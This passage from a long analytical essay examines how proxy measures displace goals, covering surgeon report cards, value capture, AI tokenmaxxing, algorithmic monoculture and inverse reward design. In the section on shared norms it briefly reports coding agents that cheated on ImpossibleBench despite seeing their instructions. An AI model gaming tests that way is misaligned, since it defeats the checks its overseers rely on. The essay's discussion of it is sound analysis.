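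To choose between these options, an organisation needs to know how people would have decided the same cases, which audits seldom show. The audit of the health programme nearly does, because doctors made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their figures barely support this. The patients who enrolled had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4 per cent under random choice.

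This does not show how the doctors would have chosen on their own, because the software had already selected the patients brought to their attention. Administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended, also affected enrolment. Ofqual could make a much cleaner comparison because it had teachers' grades and calculated grades for the same pupils, but it had no exam results to judge them by.

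Past decisions also limit what the records contain. A lender can find out whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which a model for predicting hospital readmission associated asthma with lower risk. Patients with asthma were doing well because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care. An auditor who checked the model against the hospital's records would have found it accurate on this point, but if the hospital had used it to decide who needed less care, patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

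For this reason, *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, argues for shifting focus from isolated prediction tasks to the effects of using a system. The most direct way to measure those effects is a randomised trial. The employer could randomly assign half its vacancies to the formula and half to its old interview panel, then compare callers' reports on the two groups of staff a year later. The comparison would include each method's effects on who applies and how managers treat new staff, which checks of past predictions cannot capture.

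## People and organisations that adopt the measure as the goal

An employer could narrow its evaluation without any software, so the interview panel in such a trial might share the formula's fault. Suppose the employer has for years praised the panel whenever new staff stayed twelve months. The panel's members can tell whether an applicant is patient, but they may have stopped paying attention to patience because they now think of a good hire as someone who stays.

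People can also pursue a measure while knowing that it isn't the goal, as Kerr's claims staff may have done when they overpaid. An observer could not tell from the panel's choices alone whether its members mistook the measure for the goal or were deliberately seeking praise. Changing the incentives should stop people from pursuing the measure for praise, but might not correct a mistaken belief that it is the goal.

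### Surrogation in the laboratory

A company that wants loyal customers may track the average score on a customer survey. A manager who surrogates will treat that score as loyalty itself. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) expected this because of what psychologists call attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager can judge whether a plan will raise the survey score much more easily than whether it will make customers more loyal.

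Two experiments compared managers whose pay depended on one measure of a strategy with managers whose pay depended on several. Surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, was more common with a single measure. A likely reason is that several measures can conflict. If a customer survey score rises while repeat purchases fall, a manager has to think about what both measures were meant to track.

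Pay makes such results harder to interpret, since a manager who earns more when the score rises has reason to favour it even without mistaking it for the goal. *Surrogation*, a later experiment, found that the mere presence of a measure led managers to treat it as the goal, even when no pay depended on it. It also found support for the theory that doing so takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. Weaker incentives would therefore solve only part of the problem. They are the remedy in the multitask model, which assumes that the teacher always remembers that thinking skills matter.

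In *Strategy selection, surrogation, and strategic performance measurement*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler also tested whether managers surrogate less when they have helped to choose the strategy. Making the choice reduced surrogation, but deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not. They had not expected the second result, which suggests that consulting staff and then deciding without them may not reduce surrogation. They conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because paying managers on several measures had also reduced it.

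A company can also make its measurement system more flexible. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on product innovation in which managers under a flexible system were less inclined to treat the measures as if they were the strategy.

The tendency to treat a measure as the goal may be stronger or weaker in a real job than in an experiment. Someone who has run a support centre for ten years has dealt with many angry callers who reminded them of what the survey score omits, but their bonuses may also have been tied to that score the whole time.

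### Report cards for heart surgeons

Even surgeons, who are experts and meet the people they evaluate, may let a number decide whom they treat. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The published rates were adjusted for how ill each patient had been, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

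The adjustment could use only what was in the records. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic, while the surgeon can see that one has a far more advanced case. The formula predicts the same result for both, so a surgeon who turns the sicker one away will look better. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, add that surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the adjustment is right on average, because a run of bad luck can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a run of good luck helps it.

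A hospital's surgical death rate can fall while more of its patients die. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients whose records look identical. Surgery carries a 2 per cent risk of death for 80 of them. The other 20 have complications missing from their records, and their risk is 15 per cent with surgery and 25 per cent without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, 4.6 patients die on average, a death rate of 4.6 per cent. If they refuse the 20, the death rate after surgery falls to 2 per cent, but 5 of the refused patients die on average and total deaths rise to 6.6.

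Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements among patients who had bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues looked instead at everyone who had a heart attack, because a heart attack is an emergency and hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. They used the records of 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients and about 970,000 elderly bypass patients, from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. They used hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission to estimate how ill the patient had been.

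| Change in prior-year hospital spending per patient, 1990 to 1994 | All heart-attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| All other states | +9.4% | +0.1% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but surgeons in the two states with report cards were operating on healthier people. The comparison used spending as a proxy for illness, which the audit of the health programme showed to be doubtful. But counting days in hospital gave a similar result, and any bias that stayed constant within a state would cancel out.

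After the report cards, bypass operations became more common only among heart-attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of angioplasty (a less invasive way to open blocked arteries) fell by at least 1.5 percentage points from a base of 8.8 per cent.

These sicker patients fared worse. Relative to healthier patients, their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points (the rate for all heart-attack patients was 9.4 per cent), and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Their death rate rose by 0.82 points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not statistically significant in the other. The extra operations benefited healthier patients only slightly.

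The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about 1 percentage point. An official who looked only at these patients would have concluded that report cards saved lives.

The estimates are valid only if nothing else affected heart patients in those two states at the same time. Most of the findings held when the comparison was limited to the three nearby states, although the rise in hospital costs was no longer significant. The data also end within four years of the first report card, too early to show whether poor surgeons gave up the operation or improved. Dranove and colleagues do not conclude that report cards are harmful in general. They suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, not just those who have an operation, so that a surgeon cannot improve the figure by refusing to operate.

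In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons reported that they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards. These surgeons seem to have responded to the measure deliberately, which is different from surrogation. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post on this and later research, concludes that report cards affect patient selection only when they are public, which also suggests that surgeons were protecting their reputations.

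### Value capture

Other people come to care about the number itself. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives a philosophical account of how this happens and what is wrong with it. Value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life without being altered.

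One of Nguyen's relatives went on a European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel any healthier and adjusts the target to match has not been captured by the measure, because they still judge the target by their own idea of health.

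Unlike step counters, which their users had chosen, rankings can capture people who never asked for them. Drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, Nguyen describes what happened when *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Schools had previously pursued different missions, such as legal research or service to poor communities, and applicants had to think about which kind they wanted. Once the rankings began, a school that kept to an unusual mission tended to fall in them and lose donations and applicants. Administrators may have changed course only because they had to, but most applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake.

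Nguyen had a similar experience with journal rankings. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, nobody told him to care about them, but he gradually came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the list. He became so bored with his own work that he nearly left the profession.

In a less obvious form of capture, people keep describing their values as before. An academic may sincerely say that she wants to understand the world and still judge every paper she writes by its citations. This is very close to surrogation, except that Nguyen does not require a mistake and also counts people who knowingly adopt the number as their goal.

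He therefore needs to explain what is wrong with a choice that people may make freely, and which can help them to get off the sofa. He does not object that the values come from outside, since everyone gets values from parents and friends. His argument is about fit:

1. People improve their values by living with them and noticing the results. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rock faces, and happy once he aimed to climb gracefully.
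2. Individuals and small groups know things about their own circumstances that a distant institution does not.
3. A large institution needs measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so it leaves local detail out. In England, people once measured land in hides, a hide being enough to support an average family. Its size depended on the soil and the weather, which only local people could judge. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but an acre may be fertile or barren.
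4. Anyone who adopts such a measure unchanged therefore gets a value designed for record-keeping, and loses the chance to adjust it.

If this is right, a better metric will not solve the problem, because any metric that works across a large institution has to leave out what varies from place to place. The argument's first step is the most doubtful, because people can feel bored or miserable when work is hard but worth finishing, as well as when a goal is wrong for them. If they adjust their values whenever they feel discouraged, they may end up with values that are comfortable rather than good.

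One defence of shared, simple measures is that people need them to work together and hold each other to account. Patients can check a surgeon's death rate, for example, even though they can't inspect the surgeon's private idea of good surgery. The report cards did some good in this way. After New York and Pennsylvania published them, more of the severely ill heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, whose teaching status Dranove and colleagues took as a rough sign of quality.

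Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks clear common targets are worth their drawbacks in projects such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. He proposes "value federalism", in which people settle some values at the largest scale, some in communities and some alone. He also admits that helping to set a target does not remove the problem. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities staff agreed to campaign for more posts and a more diverse faculty. Everyone may have cared about creative work as well, but they had no measure of it to put to the administration.

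This makes his position milder than it seems from the stories about step counters. It also leaves open which values belong at which scale. Surgery is a hard case because patients benefit when death rates can be compared, but can be harmed when surgeons adopt those rates as their own goal.

### Applicants who expect a machine to judge them

Law school applicants could look up what the rankings counted, but job applicants who face an automated assessment usually have to guess what it counts, and their guess may change how they present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) tested this in twelve studies with 13,342 participants.

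In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers randomly told some that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers had revealed nothing about what the assessor valued, but participants thought an AI would put more weight on analytical qualities than a person would, by 1.23 standard deviations.

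The effect was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, among 1,166 people from a sample chosen to represent the American population. In another experiment, with 1,138 people, it was 0.26 standard deviations, and participants also described themselves as more analytical when an AI was assessing them than when nobody was.

Goergen and colleagues also advertised a real event-planning job on a freelancing website, telling some freelancers that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. Among the 278 applicants, the two groups differed by 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction. The researchers say they could not guarantee random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

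In University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, De Bellis said of people's efforts to please an AI, "In the process, our humanity is lost." Four-tenths of a point on a seven-point scale is weak evidence for that conclusion. The figure also comes from people's descriptions of themselves, and someone who claims to be analytical may do the job exactly as before.

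Small shifts in answers can still affect who gets hired if some applicants exaggerate more than others, because this can change their ranking. In the representative sample, younger people changed their answers more than older people did. An employer that ranks applicants on such answers would therefore somewhat favour the young, for a reason unrelated to how they work.

Even if the employer improved its software to recognise the patience that the support centre wants, applicants who expected a machine to reward only logic might leave patience out of their written answers. People try to impress human interviewers too, but believing that the assessor is a machine seems to make them all emphasise the same qualities, whether or not the machine's criteria reward those qualities.

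### Employees who pad their use of AI

In 2026, several technology companies began to measure how much AI their staff used. They usually counted tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model processes and that companies are charged for. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays a *Financial Times* investigation into the practice at Amazon. The company set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and tracked token consumption on internal leaderboards. According to employees, some colleagues then used an in-house AI agent tool to automate unnecessary tasks just to use up tokens.

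Amazon said that token use would not count in performance reviews, but one employee told a newspaper that "Managers are looking at it". The newspaper's story relied on three employees, according to Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, so it cannot show how much of the company's AI use was padding. But it illustrates why an official promise to ignore a measure may have little effect if staff can see their managers reading it.

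The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, citing The Information, reports that an employee at Meta, rather than management, created a leaderboard that gave heavy users digital badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard". The leaderboard has since come down. Some competitors may have wanted to impress their managers, and others may just have enjoyed winning, which Nguyen considers one of the attractions of simple scores.

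Counting tokens can be reasonable if a company only wants staff to experiment, since even pointless tasks may teach them something. Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argued that everyone should maximise their token use because what matters is that employees become enthusiastic about a technology that will change how they work. But a token count is a poor measure of useful work, because an employee who solves a problem with one careful request scores lower than a colleague who leaves ten agents running all night.

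By late July, companies' costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity and tokenmaxxing was fading, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026) reports that Amazon later warned staff to stop padding their AI use. Cost gave companies a second measure, which got worse as AI use rose. There was no such second measure for sicker heart patients in New York, because the surgeons' figures did not include patients who died without an operation.

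### What automation adds

Surgeons and law schools narrowed what they did without software deciding anything. Automation speeds up this narrowing. Surgeons took several years to change which patients they chose, whereas a program can try thousands of ways to raise a score in an afternoon.

Scale is less distinctive of automated systems, since a magazine ranking based on simple arithmetic led law schools across a whole country to reorganise. But software makes it easy to score millions of people individually.

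Automation also makes decisions uniform. In the survey, 37 per cent of surgeons did not report restricting themselves to healthier patients, so a sick patient whom one surgeon turned away might find another. If every hospital used the same formula, they would all refuse the same patient. Whether such refusals are arbitrary is a separate question. Uniformity makes some mistakes easier to correct. A state could not change all its surgeons' motives at once, but the maker of the health programme's software could replace its target variable once for all its customers.

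A human evaluator's wider view also does not guarantee better treatment for people whom the measure serves badly. The surgeons could see which patients were sicker than their records suggested, and this helped them choose whom to avoid. A formula limited to those records could not have identified these patients.

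## What revising criteria means and whether only people can do it

The surgeons' conduct shows that noticing what a measure leaves out is only part of revising one's criteria. An evaluator revises its criteria when it deliberately changes, for a reason, what it counts or how much weight it gives it. People arguing about human judgment tend to treat three abilities as one: noticing a relevant fact that the scheme has no place for, changing the weight of a listed criterion, and changing the goal itself.

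### An unusual grant proposal

Suppose a charity pays for research that will help to clean up a river. Its panel marks each proposal out of ten for the applicants' publications, their method and value for money, then calculates

score = 0.5 × publications + 0.3 × method + 0.2 × value

Proposals that score 6 or more get a grant. An angling club applies and gets 8 for method and 9 for value, but only 1 for publications because its members have published almost nothing. Its overall score is 4.7, so it doesn't get a grant.

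On page four, the club mentions that one of its members has frozen a jar of river water every week since 1988. Nobody else has such samples, and they could show when a pollutant first appeared. The formula doesn't take them into account, so someone on the panel has to notice that they matter. The charity's goal doesn't need to change, because the samples already serve it. In a similar example that psychologists use, an otherwise sound forecast that someone will go to the cinema fails because the person has broken a leg.

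Another panel member might argue for giving publications less weight. Publications were included to show that applicants could do the work, and the club has plainly been doing it for decades. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the club scores 6.9 and gets its grant. But a university team with 9 for publications and 5 for everything else falls from 7.0 to 5.8 and loses its grant. Unlike the frozen jars, which affected one proposal, new weights affect every proposal, including any that the panel has already marked.

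A third member might propose changing the goal, so that the charity helps local people monitor their own river even if no research comes of it. The panel cannot use the old goal to show that the new one is better, since the old goal is what the member wants to replace. Nguyen's value capture can especially damage this ability to revise goals, because someone who has adopted a number as their goal has little left to judge the number by.

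Software already changes its weights when somebody retrains it, but the target variable stays the same. Any claim that machines cannot revise criteria must therefore rest mainly on their inability to notice when criteria need revising and to change the goal.

### Judging a case on its own merits

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought there were some things about which nobody could "pronounce rightly in general terms". German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

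Binns separates individual justice from two other things people want from a fair decision, consistency and egalitarian fairness. Consistency means treating like cases alike, and software is good at this because the same inputs normally produce the same output. Egalitarian fairness means that people should not lose out because of circumstances beyond their control, such as their race or their parents' income. Developers can promote this too, for example by treating an exam mark as more impressive if the candidate sat the exam in a second language.

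Neither of these provides individual justice as Binns defines it. A trained model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. The measure computer scientists call "individual fairness" requires similar people to get similar results, but on this view, applying it still means generalising about groups, though smaller ones.

The obvious repair is to add features, which can make a rule more individualised. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) gives the example of a lending rule that uses an applicant's occupation as well as age and address. But most such rules have fixed inputs and cannot use a feature that was absent from the training data. The charity could add a box for irreplaceable samples after seeing the anglers' proposal, but the next unusual proposal will probably differ in some other way.

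People may not meet Binns's definition either. A panel member who thinks old water samples are valuable is presumably generalising from other cases in which old samples were useful. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) has a milder definition, under which an individualised decision may use information about other people as long as it does not ignore relevant information about this one. For example, a doctor might put an older patient on a ventilator because that patient is in good health and likely to survive. The doctor is relying on what happened to other patients, but is also considering this patient's health.

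I find the milder definition more convincing, and it weakens the case that only people can revise criteria. Under this definition, what matters is how many of the relevant facts an evaluator can take in and use well. Software that reads the whole proposal can take in more than a formula that uses three marks. Binns also suggests that a person can reason about mitigating circumstances in ways an algorithm could not. That was a fair description of most decision software in 2019. Language models can now discuss mitigating circumstances at length, although this does not show that they would weigh them well.

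People can also have plenty of facts and use few of them. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 study in which university counsellors predicted students' grades. The counsellors had interviews, personality tests and vocational tests, as well as each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The rank and aptitude score accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions, but only 31 per cent of the variation in the actual grades. The counsellors had relied too heavily on those two numbers and made no systematic use of the other information.

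### Rules, standards and fettered discretion

Lawyers have argued over a similar choice for much longer. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what counts. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of that to whoever judges the case. Rules are easier to predict and to apply equally, but a standard makes it easier to take into account that a driver was speeding to a hospital.

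Under English administrative law, an official who has been given a discretion by Parliament may not "fetter" it by following a rigid policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry had the power to give grants for new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that a ministry with many applications could have a policy this precise, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry had listened to British Oxygen, so the House of Lords upheld the refusal.

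The doctrine therefore protects a chance to be heard but does not guarantee an exception. If a public body ran the river fund, it could probably use the score for nearly every proposal, but someone would have to be willing to read page four. If the system made the final decision and nobody could hear objections, that would look very much like a fettered discretion.

Officials who are free to listen may still decide as a formula would. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release each defendant on a personal bond or demand cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, that would reproduce the decisions from facts such as age, charge and earlier warrants. The best trees matched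 between about 60 and 99 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate.

The researchers removed the roughly 18 per cent of cases that no good tree could explain. They then found that a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Removing those cases first made the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were.

Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the discarded cases and attributed them all to noise. Some contained errors on the form, and in others the magistrate knew about charges in another county. But some decisions depended on details that the data had no field for. In one pair, both men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and was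 not given a personal bond. It is odd to call this noise, because the magistrate had noticed a relevant fact that the scheme left out.

Discretion also led to inconsistent decisions. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite results in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. A defendant cannot choose the magistrate, and a lawyer would struggle to predict the result without knowing who was on duty.

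### Filling gaps from shared norms

A magistrate needs no instruction to distinguish a bruised ankle from a beaten child. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) uses the economics and law of contracts to explain where such judgments come from. Contracts nearly always have gaps because the people who write them cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, a court may be unable to check some of what matters, and the parties may prefer to settle certain points later. The rewards people write for machines have gaps for much the same reasons.

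In their example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward does not depend on vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with an equivalent per-box contract would walk around the vase. The contract does not mention vases either, but the worker takes it to include an implied term against breaking things. A worker who ignored that term might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

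Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think engineers cannot write all the missing norms into the machine, just as nobody can write a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes contain medical supplies that injured patients urgently need, nobody will care if the machine breaks the vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will stop them from recovering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the machine needs the ability to predict what the people around it would condemn, and a reason to avoid doing it.

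This explains quite well how people notice that criteria need revising. The panel member who stops at page four senses that the charity's donors would think it foolish to turn away the only samples in existence. It explains less when the donors disagree. Some may want published science and others a local monitoring group, and even a panel skilled at reading norms can't use that skill to decide which preference should prevail.

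The contrast between the worker and the robot also holds only if the worker is decent. Kerr's claims staff could presumably have guessed that their employer did not want to overpay, and some surgeons knowingly turned away sick patients. Even people who understand the norm well will exploit a gap in the criteria if the incentive is strong enough.

Machines have also changed since 2019. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and most could probably explain why a removal worker should not break a vase. But a machine must also give weight to the disapproval it predicts. The coding agents that cheated in *ImpossibleBench* could see their instructions, so they were less like the robot that didn't know about the vase than like a worker who knows about it but is in a hurry.

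### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes one way to build some doubt into a machine, which is to have a robot treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted instead of taking it literally. The designer wrote the reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they wanted in those situations but poor evidence for others.

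They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward that works well in the training environment. In symbols, if w is the reward the designer really wants and w̃ is the one the designer writes down,

P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β × true value, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

The higher the number β, the less often the designer writes down a reward that works badly in training. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate from w̃ how probable each possible value of w is.

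Suppose a designer trains a robot to cross dirt and avoid grass on its way to a target, but forgets about lava. The designer might have wanted a lava square to count as −10, 0 or +10. Because training includes no lava, the robot behaves the same way under all three values, so the written reward gives no reason to favour any of them. A robot that takes the written reward literally uses whatever value it happens to give lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treats lava's value as uncertain and can plan for the worst of the three by going around.

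Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the squares on the test maps were lava. In the harder tests, the robot could not detect lava directly and had only 50 measurements for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. It still avoided the lava when the designer had defined the reward directly on those measurements. Both this robot and a robot that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could then mistake lava for a target. The other robot had to estimate its uncertainty about the reward from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which was harder.

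The charity's form, like the classifier, limits what the evaluator can see of a case. Once a clerk has reduced the anglers' proposal to a 1, an 8 and a 9, an evaluator that receives only those marks can't learn about the frozen jars, however cautious it is about the weights. The same is true of a human panel member who sees only the marks.

Caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that plans for the worst will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, since it has no evidence about either. A grant program built this way might detect that its weights are a poor guide to a proposal from an angling club, and then refuse it to be safe. They expect the remedy to be having the robot ask the designer. A person would then see page four, but would still have to decide what the samples were worth.

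The method also assumes that a true reward exists and that the robot's list of candidates includes something close to it. The robot revises its estimate of what the designer wants, but it cannot conclude that the designer should want something else.

Language models can go further, because they can suggest criteria that nobody listed. The model that rewrote the grading rubric for Quinn and colleagues did this, but recorded outcomes determined whether each new rubric was an improvement, so the model revised the criteria and not the goal. A model could just as easily suggest a new goal for the river charity, but neither the model nor the trustees would have a recorded outcome to show that the suggestion was right.

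### One rule across a whole sector

The anglers might take their samples to a museum or a water company, just as a patient whom one surgeon refused might find another. Having a variety of evaluators can therefore partly substitute for revising criteria, even if no single evaluator ever changes its own.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) say their main objection to automated decisions in hiring and lending is the loss of this variety. They first argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer does not in itself wrong the applicant. Interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, for example, is arbitrary because it does nothing for the employer's own aims. But an applicant who complained would in effect be claiming that the employer owes applicants a duty to act in the employer's own interest, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe a stranger that duty. Decisions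 based on race and broken promises about how the employer will choose are wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter that draws on their work, is stricter. It argues that people who make high-stakes decisions owe those affected some justification, out of respect for their interests, and that being able to apply to another employer may do little to change this. That seems right about respect, but it leaves open how good the justification has to be.

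Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem appears when many employers use the same rule. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same rule, the chance is one in five. Good applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections in both cases, but the shared rule concentrates them all on the same people. Human interviewers have some prejudices in common, so the chance of being rejected by all ten of them lies between these two figures.

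Shutting someone out of most of a job market is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. Creel and Hellman add that even a rule that works well for each employer may not justify that harm. They also warn that separate companies can make the same mistakes if they train their software on the same data.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined records from the hiring software supplier pymetrics and found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. But very few applicants had applied to more than one employer using the same model,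 so the effect in that dataset was small. Records from one supplier also cannot show whether rival suppliers' software makes the same mistakes.

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman favour adding some randomness. If ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, one model might pick out all ten except Juan, and another all ten except Alice. Each would be right about 999 people, so an employer would have no reason to prefer either. If each decision uses a model drawn at random from a set of good ones, neither Juan nor Alice will be rejected for every job.

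This works when the models disagree, but it doesn't help when they all omit the same feature. If every model in the set uses only publications, method and value, and weights publications heavily, they may all reject the anglers. For that kind of omission, variety has to come from evaluators who consider different information.

Variety in decisions is not always desirable, either. Disagreement between employers gives an applicant another chance, but a defendant in Houston cannot take the case to a more sympathetic magistrate. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where people have a separate claim to decisions that are not arbitrary.

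### Who may change the criteria

Suppose a language model reads the anglers' proposal and recommends that the panel add a criterion for irreplaceable evidence. Even an excellent recommendation does not give the model the authority to adopt the criterion. The panel has that authority because the trustees appointed it, and they can demand its reasons, overrule it or replace it. The panel's authority is also limited. A member who votes for the club because they think the charity ought to support local monitoring may have a better goal than the trustees do, but only the trustees have the authority to change the charity's goal.

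For noticing and reweighting, the model could sensibly propose changes and the panel decide on them. Letting the model adopt its own proposals would be riskier. Applicants might apply without knowing the criteria, and if the model were also rewarded for scoring well on them, it might come to favour criteria that were easy to meet.

Unauthorised revision already happens. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that a written policy is often too vague to turn directly into code, so programmers make their own judgment calls and in effect take over the power to set policy. Their choices may go unnoticed because the finished software applies them every time.

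The same chapter observes that human review leaves room to expand the criteria, but one of its examples suggests that having a person present isn't enough. An assessor visited someone to determine whether they were entitled to a state-funded carer. The form had a field for foot problems, and the assessor recorded that there were none because the person was an amputee. The assessor evidently knew about the amputation, but the system had no place to record it.

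Courts have sometimes treated a human decision-maker as a sufficient safeguard. *Supervising Automated Decisions* discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing his COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that this had denied him an individualised sentence. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, because the score had not been the determining factor and judges were free to depart from it. The chapter argues that a judge cannot give a score the right weight without knowing how it was calculated. The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, which makes it harder for judges to tell when they should depart from a score.

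Much of the contrast between people and machines therefore comes from an organisation's choices about what information reaches the evaluator, whether anyone may depart from the score, and who has to answer for the result. The main remaining difference is that people have given each other, but so far not software, the authority to change the goal.

Binns also points out that people kept available for unusual cases may apply their judgment unevenly. If the charity rereads a proposal only when the applicant complains, a club with a retired lawyer among its members will get a careful review, while the formula's decision will stand for a shyer club. Rereading a random sample of the refusals would be fairer but would miss most of the proposals that deserved a second look.

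## Studies of how human evaluators' criteria change

The river charity's panel learned that old water samples mattered by reading a proposal that contained some. Researchers have seen something similar in people who grade the output of language models, though it is often hard to tell whether these people improved their criteria or just changed their grades.

### Criteria that appear during grading

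A company that uses a language model to write thousands of product descriptions cannot read them all, so its developers write automated checks. A check may be a few lines of code that count words, or an instruction to a second language model to judge the tone. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write such checks. EvalGen suggests criteria and produces several versions of a check for each one, while the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the version for each criterion that best matches those marks.

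Nine practitioners who had built such systems used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. They had to write checks for a model that was told to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before settling on any criteria. While grading, one of them discovered rules that were not in the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

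The participants needed criteria to grade, but they could work out their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. The term covers any change in an evaluator's standards, including unintended changes, so it is broader than revision.

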